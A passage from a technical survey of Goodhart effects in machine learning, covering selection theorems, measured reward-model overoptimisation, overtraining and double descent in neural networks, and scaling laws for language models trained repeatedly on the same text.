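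These figures assume a goal with an upper limit. If the goal has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail, and the measure remains excellent at the extremes if the discrepancy's tail is lighter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions for a discrepancy that is independent of the goal. If the discrepancy's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, strong selection on the measure returns the expected goal to its unselected average, whereas a sufficiently light tail lets an unbounded goal grow without limit.

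### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

If the discrepancy between a measure and true quality is independent of that quality, it can eliminate the benefit of selecting on the measure but cannot make selection harmful. Better candidates need less luck to reach any given threshold, so those that reach it are on average at least as good as the whole pool. Selection can do harm, as the strong version of Goodhart's law predicts, only if bad candidates tend to have larger discrepancies than good ones.

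El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal's value is lowest. As the minimum score required on the measure rises, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence more systematically. If G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance c, the fraction of each gain that is real becomes

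(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps this fraction positive. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. The goal then gets worse from the first step, even though neither quantity has a heavy tail.

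In their second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The discrepancy is at least 1, and in one version of the example, a candidate with goal g has a discrepancy above x with probability exp(−g(x² − 1)). The chance of a discrepancy above 10 is therefore about 37% for a nearly worthless candidate with g = 0.01, but about 1 in 10⁴³ for an average candidate with g = 1.

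Raising the bar helps at first, because candidates with a high goal also score well. The expected goal rises from 1 with no selection to about 1.8 at a bar of 4, then drops to 0.14 at a bar of 10 and 0.0025 at 20. Beyond that it falls roughly as 1/m², where m is the bar, so doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. In this family of examples, a discrepancy with a lighter tail makes the expected goal fall faster, because the few large discrepancies that remain belong to even worse candidates. Heavy tails are therefore a poor warning sign by themselves, and which candidates have the large discrepancies matters more.

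Majka and El-Mhamdi also redefine the categories by where the expected goal ends up, and add a benign one:

| Category | Expected goal as the bar rises | Nearest form of benchmark overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and M stays informative | Diminishing returns at most |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, though the correlation with M among survivors fades to zero | Diminishing returns |
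| Weak | Stays below a limit that is short of its maximum | Decoupling, once it is flat or falling |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Decoupling |

The Gaussian example is benign. "Strong" now describes more severe cases than it did in 2024, so the earlier power-law example, in which the goal returns to its average, counts as weak under the new definitions.

### How well the theorems fit benchmarks

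The theorems describe what happens to a fixed pool of candidates as the cutoff score becomes more extreme. On a leaderboard, the cutoff can't exceed 100%, and researchers keep adding candidates based on earlier winners.

The discrepancy on an ordinary accuracy benchmark is also unlikely to have a heavy tail. For models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality makes large deviations at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. Honest selection among existing models therefore cannot cause decoupling through a power-law tail, but decoupling can still happen in other ways. The majority-vote attack builds a new candidate whose discrepancy is large by design. Contamination can give a weak model a discrepancy of 30 points when a strong one has room for only 5, and this kind of dependence between discrepancy and model strength makes the goal fall.

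The theorems apply even less well to the training loop, which does not select the best candidates from a pool. Applying them there would require a probability distribution over the weights that training is likely to reach, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is unclear which distribution to use. They leave open whether their approach can predict overfitting in neural networks.

### Reward models: a measured rise and fall

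In 2022, OpenAI produced the best-known measurements of how performance on a goal rises and then falls as developers optimise a model for a proxy. Developers often train a language model to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. This predicted preference is only a proxy for the real one.

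In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise that score.

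They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses in units called nats how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

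Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, it typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

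Gao and colleagues point out that the Gaussian formula cannot produce this fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would go on rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from the theory, which rules out a fall if scores are light-tailed and error is independent of quality. They found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, so they attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

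The size of the reward model mattered more than the size of the language model being optimised. Larger reward models had a smaller β, but language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This gives little support for extending the ten-point example to reward models, though the comparison covers only two sizes of language model.

### What later work changed

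The same pattern appears with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the pattern when a language model graded answers against a written list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose, but the stronger judge is still a model, and its score is not a measure of real medical quality.

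Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly dropping some of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was a constant target. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without this change and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons also helps. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrinks with each round of retraining, but the improvement levels off after about three rounds.

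Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*: the highest achievable gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and the rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square-root term by only 40%. The safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who optimises harder without collecting more data will eventually pass the peak.

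Some imperfect measures can be optimised without systematic harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. The proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling cannot do systematic harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can change as the number of samples grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

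Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance, because they don't know how their measure differs from their goal, and should therefore assume that strong optimisation will cross it. They are right that developers cannot locate it if they see only the measure, which rises both before and after the turning point. But this is too pessimistic if developers can also measure the goal occasionally. Gao and colleagues predicted the curve of gold scores well beyond their first data because they had some gold scores to fit it to. Fresh test sets can supply the equivalent for a benchmark.

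## Why a network trained for long on fixed data can get worse on new data

Training data usually contains label noise, meaning labels that are wrong or impossible to predict from the input. For example, a spam filter's training set may include newsletters that users marked as spam by mistake. The filter first learns what spam generally looks like, which helps on new mail. If training continues, the algorithm can lower the training error further only by also fitting the mistakes, and the filter may start rejecting good newsletters. Developers often guard against this with early stopping, ending training when performance on held-out data stops improving.

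That account is right for only some models. A linear model with two weights is enough to show how performance on new data gets worse and what that depends on.

### A model with two weights

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the training labels follow a linear rule plus random noise, and the features are uncorrelated, so that we can study each weight separately. (One can always rotate correlated features into uncorrelated combinations, which theorists call directions.)

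For one direction, let w be the true weight, v the model's current weight and L the variance of the training inputs. Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves v downhill on the training error:

dv/dt = L(w − v) + g

The first term pulls v towards the true weight. The pull is weak when L is small, because the weight on a feature that hardly varies has little effect on the training error. The second term, g, is the chance correlation between the feature and the noise in the training set. Across possible training sets, g has mean zero and variance sL, where s is the noise variance divided by the number of examples.

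Starting from v = 0, the solution is

v(t) = (1 − e^(−Lt)) × (w + g/L)

So the weight heads for w + g/L and ends up wrong by g/L. Now suppose that test inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. Squaring the difference between v and w, averaging over the noise and adding up the directions gives the excess test error, which is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable:

excess test error = Σ [e^(−2Lt) w² + (1 − e^(−Lt))² s/L]

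The first term is the part of the rule the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks towards zero. The second is the noise the model has fitted, and it grows from zero to s/L. A direction with a small L is therefore slow to learn and eventually adds the most error from noise. The training error exceeds its minimum by an average of Σ e^(−2Lt)(Lw² + s), which can only fall.

Take two directions with L = 1 and L = 0.01, and let w = 1 and s = 0.05 in both.

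| Training time | 0 | 3 | 18 | 50 | 100 | 300 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess test error | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 5.05 |
| Remaining training error | 1.11 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Both errors fall until about t = 18. After that, the training error falls by another 0.042 while the test error rises by 4.17, leaving the model much worse on new data than before training. This is decoupling in the training loop. Nearly all of the rise in test error comes from the weak direction. The strong direction's error reaches its minimum of 0.048 at about t = 3 and ends at 0.050.

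The example is harsh because the test inputs vary a hundred times more in the weak direction than the training inputs. If they varied as little as the training inputs, the excess test error would fall from 1.01 to about 0.06, then rise late in training to end at 0.10. The finished model would still be far better than the untrained one. More data also helps. With ten times as many examples, s drops to 0.005, and the excess test error in the original example reaches a minimum of 0.34 near t = 110 and ends at 0.51.

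### Why the size of the model matters

A gap between training and test variance can arise by chance when data is limited. Advani and Saxe (2017) calculated the size of this gap for models with many weights in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. In their setup, a "teacher" network labels random inputs and adds noise, and a "student" network trains on the results. The inputs are drawn from a distribution with equal variance in every direction, but in a finite sample the variance differs between directions by an amount that depends on α, the number of examples per weight.

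By random matrix theory, the smallest non-zero variance on their scale is (√α − 1)², where α is the number of examples per weight. With two examples per weight, that is 0.17. With one, it is zero, so some directions have a variance close to zero, the term s/L becomes enormous, and long training ruins the model. With half an example per weight, the smallest non-zero variance rises to 0.09. Half of the directions have no variance, so the pull and the noise are both zero and the weights never move along them. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. The starting weights along them must be small, because training never corrects them.

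Overtraining is therefore worst when the number of weights matches the number of examples, as with the ten-parameter curve through ten points. A smaller or larger model overtrains less.

Simulations with nonlinear networks showed the same peak. Advani and Saxe used a teacher with 30 hidden neurons and 300 training examples in which the noise was as strong as the signal. They gave the students between 1 and 16,326 hidden neurons and trained only the output weights. Overtraining peaked at around 300 hidden neurons. The largest student did best with early stopping, but without it the best student had only about 60 hidden neurons. Long training therefore harmed very large networks less than medium-sized ones, but it still harmed them. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, early stopping made almost no difference to the largest networks. The pattern also appeared, less sharply,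 in networks trained on 1,024 images to tell handwritten 7s from 9s.

A penalty on large weights can replace early stopping. In the example with two weights, a penalty of strength b multiplies the final weight in each direction by L/(L + b). This barely changes the weight in the strong direction but greatly shrinks the weight in the weak one. With b = 0.05, the fully trained model has an excess test error of 0.881. Stopping at the best time gives a slightly higher error, 0.883, because both directions must stop at the same time, although the best time is about 3 units for one and 18 for the other. Across the cases that Advani and Saxe plotted, early stopping came within 3% of the best possible penalty.

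Overtraining requires reusing the data. If every step uses new examples, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the slope of the population error, and Advani and Saxe point out that overtraining then cannot happen. The number of epochs therefore matters more than the number of steps, including for language models that train repeatedly on the same text.

### Learning features and then unlearning them

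Unlike a linear model, a neural network also builds its own features. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies what happens to those features during long training. In the paper's main case, the label is a nonlinear function of a high-dimensional input's component along a single hidden direction, plus noise. The network has m hidden neurons, and the number of examples stays in fixed proportion to the number of weights as m grows.

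If the output weights start small, training goes through three periods:

1. In a time that does not depend on m, the neurons turn towards the hidden direction. Training error and test error fall together, with almost no gap between them.
2. Between that time and a time of order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant. The output weights grow.
3. At times of order m and beyond, the output weights approach a size proportional to √m, which is what fitting the noise requires. The training error goes to zero and the test error climbs.

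In the last period, the neurons also lose their alignment with the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. By the end, the network's test error is about the same as that of a method whose features were fixed before it was given any data, so the network has lost the advantage it gained by learning features.

The periods are separate because the output weights grow slowly, while the rest of the network adjusts quickly to their current size. A network can't fit much noise until those weights are large, and they take longer to reach that size in a wider network. At a fixed ratio of data to weights, overfitting therefore starts later in larger networks, although their greater capacity might suggest it would start sooner. If the output weights start large, the network skips part or all of the feature learning and generalises poorly from the beginning.

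Most of these results come from a statistical physics method that approximates the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Simulations of real two-layer networks matched the approximation well. Montanari and Urbani rigorously prove a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small at least up to times well below m^(1/4). They conclude that training to interpolation, where the model fits the training data perfectly, including its noise, is generally worse than stopping earlier.

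### Image classifiers learn patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues looked for the same order of events in image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also trained small convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, on CIFAR-10. They replaced 20% to 80% of the training data with noise, either random labels or random images.

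With random labels, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the networks fitted the noise. To measure how complicated the networks' decisions were, the researchers also searched for a change to each image that would alter the predicted class but be too small for a person to notice. The share of images with such a change rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones, which suggests that fitting noise requires more complicated boundaries between classes.

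Another experiment explains why networks learn the patterns first. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for a single epoch, each from different starting weights, and counted how many misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, almost all the networks got certain examples right and almost all got certain others wrong. With noise, the error rate varied much less from example to example. Many real examples share a pattern, so one adjustment to the weights improves the predictions for all of them, whereas each random label needs its own adjustment.

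The experiments were also an early hint that larger networks handle noise better. The best validation performance required more hidden neurons on noisy MNIST data than on clean data. Arpit and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others. They found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

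Stopping when the test error first rises assumes that it will go on rising. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found deep networks whose test error fell, rose and then fell again over many epochs, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. They also found double descent as they increased the size of the model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, test error peaks where a model can only just fit the training set, and the peak is most prominent with label noise. The proposed intuition is the same as for the ten-parameter curve, which has only one way to fit its points. A larger model has many ways to fit its training data, and gradient descent tends to find a good one, though nobody fully understood why.

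Later experiments narrowed down the conditions for double descent. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, at several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels, and averaged ten runs per setting. Below 2.5% label noise, double descent did not appear at any width. At 10%, it was strong in the wider networks and weak or absent in the narrow ones. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) used convolutional networks with 20% noisy labels and found double descent only in networks wide enough to fit the training data. In narrower networks, test error did not fall again within 4,000 epochs.

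Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that longer training acts like a larger model, so a single run passes through the same peak. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, propose instead that parts of a model overfit at different times. In a linear model, each direction has its own U-shaped error curve, and if the curves reach their low points at very different times, their sum can fall, rise, and fall again.

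We can see this by changing the numbers in the two-weight example. Heckel and Yilmaz let test inputs vary as much as training inputs, which multiplies each direction's error by L. With s = 1, w² = 1 in the strong direction and w² = 200 in the weak one, the total error starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.5 as the strong direction learns its part of the rule. It rises to 2.8 as that direction absorbs noise, then falls to 1.7 by about t = 110 as the weak direction learns its part. Finally, it rises to 2.0 as the weak direction absorbs noise too. If both directions had reached their low points at the same time, the total error would have fallen to 1.2 instead of 1.7.

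Heckel and Yilmaz tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned much faster than the others. Reducing its step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. Reducing the step size in the second half of ResNet-18's layers also removed the double descent.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the shape of a curve, because they change the supposed cause and the effect disappears. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* reports a supporting result from changing the data. Double descent vanished when the experimenters kept only the 100 directions in which the images varied most, as one would expect if weak directions caused it. Heckel and Yilmaz also argue that the effect does not require more parameters than examples. Narrow networks did not show the effect in the 2022 experiments, but this doesn't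 refute the claim, since those networks did not fit the noise either.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

How much does it cost to fit all the noise? Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify training methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit:

| Class | Test error with unlimited data | Example |
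|---|---|---|
| Benign | Falls to the lowest level any model could reach | Some methods that average over nearby examples |
| Tempered | Settles above that level, but below chance | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or reaches chance level in classification | A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points |

Copying the label of the nearest training example is tempered. Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels in a large set of emails that are otherwise easy to sort. The training email nearest to a new one is almost always of the right kind, but its label is wrong 20% of the time, so the method has a 20% error rate however much data it uses. The harm is proportional to the noise because each wrong label affects only the emails nearest to it. Taking a majority vote among neighbours, with more neighbours as the data grows, is benign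 because the correct labels outvote the flipped ones. The polynomial is catastrophic because bending it through one wrong point changes its values everywhere.

Earlier theory found that fitting noise could be benign, mostly in problems with more dimensions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues argue that in practice the dimension is fixed while the data grows, and that deep networks are then tempered. They trained a wide residual network, a type of deep image network, to interpolation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Flipping more labels raised the test error, and larger training sets did not remove the difference. Networks behaved benignly when training was stopped early. They found the same contrast on MNIST between a network trained for one epoch and an identical one trained to interpolation.

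This taxonomy describes how well a method performs with unlimited training data, not how its performance changes during training, so it doesn't directly show decoupling. A tempered method may have kept improving on new data until its last epoch. But if the same network is benign after a short run and tempered after a long one, the extra training must have made it worse on new data, at least when there is enough training data.

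### When test loss rises but accuracy holds

Whether a classifier gets worse can depend on what one measures. Accuracy counts only whether the highest-scoring class is the right one. Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. For two classes, it is

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

where the margin is positive for a correct answer, negative for a wrong one, and larger in size when the model is more confident. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by making all its margins larger.

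Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 test images right with a margin of 2, and 10 wrong with a margin of −2. Its average test loss is 0.33. If further training multiplies every margin by five, its accuracy stays at 90%, but the test loss rises to 1.00 because the network now assigns very high confidence to its ten wrong answers. If all its training margins also grew from 2 to 10, the training loss would fall from 0.13 to 0.00005.

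This network has decoupled when measured by test loss, but on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy it has only stopped improving. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model's probabilities. For example, a doctor who reviews only the cases in which the model is unsure would miss its confident mistakes.

### Networks that fit all the noise and keep improving

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested the usual advice to stop training early and found that large, deep networks did not need it. Their training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Because the automobiles' labels were random, a network could learn them only by memorising each one. The researchers tracked each network's error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share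 of training automobiles for which its answer still did not match the random label.

The experiments compared a network with fixed random features, convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and residual networks with about 16 and 28 layers. Each came in three sizes, with roughly 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The trainable networks ran for 1,500 epochs, and each curve is an average of 28 to 30 runs. Training used no dropout, weight penalty or data augmentation, which are common ways to limit overfitting.

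The test error of the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower networks rose while they memorised the automobiles, as the textbooks describe. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and it hardly rose afterwards.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs, because automobiles look nothing like either animal and a network might store their labels without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their best average test error after memorising all the random labels. Some of them then got visibly worse, though by less than the shallow networks did. With a more standard training recipe (cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a falling step size), all five deep architectures stayed close to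 their best error. Changing the optimiser, batch size or number of images did not change the main pattern.

The networks fit the noise only in the sense that they put every random label on the correct side of the threshold. Their training loss was still above zero and falling when the runs ended. The result is also somewhat at odds with the finding of Mallinar and colleagues that stopping early turns tempered overfitting into benign overfitting. This may be because their categories of overfitting describe what happens as the data grows without limit, whereas the largest training set in the new experiments had 9,216 images.

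### Three regimes in theory

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that, for a kernel method, the best test error can come after the model has fitted all the noise. A kernel method uses a function, called the kernel, to measure how similar a new input is to each training input. It predicts the new input's label by multiplying each similarity by a learned coefficient and adding the results. In their setup, a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule.

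When the inputs have many dimensions, the kernel splits into two parts. A linear part, of strength μ₁, lets the method carry the rule over to new inputs. The remaining part, of strength μ⋆, is close to zero between different inputs and matters only when an input is compared with itself. It gives each training example a private correction that can absorb a random label. Everything then depends on whether the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ is above or below

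c(ε) = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

which is 1.03 when 10% of labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%.

| Regime | μ₁/μ⋆ | Test error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-dominated | Above c(ε) | Falls, then rises, so early stopping helps |
| Critical | Equal to c(ε) | Falls to the end, and ends lower than any other kernel in the family at any time |
| Fact-dominated | Below c(ε) | Falls to the end, but ends higher than in the critical case |

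The example with two weights helps explain why, because a weight penalty there cut the final error from 5.05 to 0.88. At the end of training, the private corrections affect predictions on new inputs exactly as such a penalty of strength b = (μ⋆/μ₁)² would, multiplying the learned weight in each direction by L/(L + b). The kernel method gets the same benefit while still fitting every training label. The private part has to be strong enough that the method doesn't fit the noise through the directions that also carry the rule, but not so strong that the method shrinks the rule along with the noise.

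Whether early stopping helps does not depend on the number of examples per input dimension, but how much it helps does. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, it helps only when more than 26% of the labels are random. The benefit can be small, and the contours on the researchers' map of it run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. In experiments with a common kernel on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose after a best point in some cases and not in others. The experiments also showed that a kernel that doesn't need early stopping can still have a high test error.

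The theory does not explain deep networks. A kernel is fixed before training, whereas a deep network changes its features as it learns, and nobody has shown that deep networks reach a similar balance between shared rules and private corrections. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also leave open how much of the effect comes from size, depth or architecture. Theories that model changing features, such as Montanari and Urbani's, conclude that early stopping is better. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiments, because these theories describe two-layer networks, which also got worse in the experiments. No theory of feature learning in deep networks yet reaches the opposite conclusion about early stopping.

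### Which conditions lead to decoupling

Noise is the best-supported condition. If s is zero in the linear model, the harmful term disappears and the test error can only fall. But a lot of noise is not enough to cause decoupling. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová raised the share of random labels to 80% for one of their residual networks, its test error was higher but still levelled off near its lowest value.

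The next factor is the size of the model relative to the data, and the risk is greatest when a model can only just fit its training set. Architecture also has an effect separate from parameter count. At similar numbers of trained parameters per image, the two-layer networks got worse late in training and the deeper ones did not.

Regularisation methods, which discourage a model from fitting noise, can prevent or delay the damage. Arpit and colleagues compared several of these methods and found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, was the best at slowing memorisation without hurting performance on real data. The large, deep networks in the main 2026 experiment avoided the damage without dropout or a weight penalty, so these methods are not always necessary.

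Long training on fixed data therefore does not always lead to decoupling. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers trained on fewer than 10,000 images for at most 2,000 epochs. Test error could still rise with further training, and detecting that would require held-out data.

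## What happens when language models are trained repeatedly on the same text

Developers have trained most large language models for only about one epoch, which leaves little room for the late overfitting seen in image classifiers. They may not be able to do this for much longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training, the main stage of training on general text, grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times the compute but only 16% more text. They could use the extra compute to train larger models, repeat text, or both. Text is already scarce in some languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) notes that filtering one large web collection leaves only around 100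 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the next token, measured in nats. A loss of 3.4 nats means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens (e^3.4 ≈ 30, the perplexity). The loss on the training text is the number that training optimises, and the loss on held-out text from the same source estimates population performance.

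Training loss and held-out loss decouple when a language model is trained on the same text enough times. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, held-out loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached this minimum in fewer epochs. The practical question is how to predict where the decoupling starts.

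### A scaling law for text used once

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's final loss from its size and its training data. Researchers fit them to many small training runs and use them to plan expensive ones. The standard law for a single epoch, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (weights), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict the next word. The second term is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

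*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted this law to 60 single-epoch runs and got E = 1.84, A = 217, a = 0.30, B = 4,964 and b = 0.427. For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, the three terms are 1.84, 0.66 and 1.41, which gives a loss of 3.90, with more than a third of it due to the shortage of data.

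Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The scaling law assumes that all the tokens are different. If a developer has only U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first epoch, the model processes U(1 + R) tokens, but the repeated tokens may improve it less than new ones would.

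### Two laws for repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition of a text is worth a constant fraction less than the one before. They replaced D in the data term with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

For small R this is close to U(1 + R), so the first repetitions count almost as much as new text. For large R it levels off at U(1 + R\*). They estimated R\* at about 15.4, so by this formula, training repeatedly on a text is never worth more than training once on about 16.4 times as much fresh text. They treated surplus parameters the same way, with a separate constant.

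Their experiments supported the early part of the curve. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. In this setting, training on the same data up to four times barely raised the loss compared with using new data.

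The formula lets the benefit of repetition shrink to zero but not become negative, so it can describe diminishing returns but not decoupling. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, such as those with 44 epochs, loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. They removed such outliers before fitting because the formula could not represent them, and they expected suitable regularisation to prevent the rise.

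Lovelace and colleagues kept the runs that got worse and added a penalty. In the simplest version,

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

Repeated tokens now count fully as data in the third term, but they also add to a penalty that grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. The constant P scales the penalty. With no extra epochs, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

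The table compares the two laws for the model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens, using constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the same set of runs (R\* = 7.75 and P = 0.023).

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss, gradual decay | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
| Predicted loss, with penalty | 3.90 | 3.57 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.36 |

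The two laws nearly agree up to four epochs. Beyond that, under the first, a developer should keep training for as long as the budget allows, while under the second, sixteen epochs are no better than four.

### The best number of epochs

The penalty law gives the turning point directly. One more epoch lowers the data term at a rate of bB/(U^b(1 + R)^(b+1)), which shrinks as R grows. It raises the penalty at a constant rate of PN/U. Loss is lowest where the two rates are equal:

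bB / (U^b(1 + R)^(b+1)) = PN/U

Rearranging gives

(1 + R)^(b+1) = b·B·U^(1−b) / (P·N)

where 1 + R is the total number of epochs. If the right-hand side is below one, a single epoch is best.

N appears only in the denominator, so larger models should be trained for fewer epochs. Under the law, another epoch benefits a large and a small model equally, but the penalty is bigger for the large one. With 200 million unique tokens and the constants above, the best number of epochs is about 14 for a model with 125 million parameters, 8 for 250 million, 5 for 500 million and 3 for a billion. Doubling the model's size cuts this number by 38%, and doubling the amount of unique text raises it by 32%.

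These figures come from the simplified, one-parameter penalty. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a version with four constants, in which doubling the number of extra epochs roughly triples the penalty. For the model with 250 million parameters, that version gives a penalty of 0.135 nats at eight epochs instead of 0.20, but the best number of epochs is still about eight.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested the same idea with different text and a different optimiser. They measured the extra loss from repetition by comparing each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. This extra loss followed a power law in R·N/U, the same quantity as in the penalty, with an exponent of 1.07. Of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss, which the gradual-decay law rules out.

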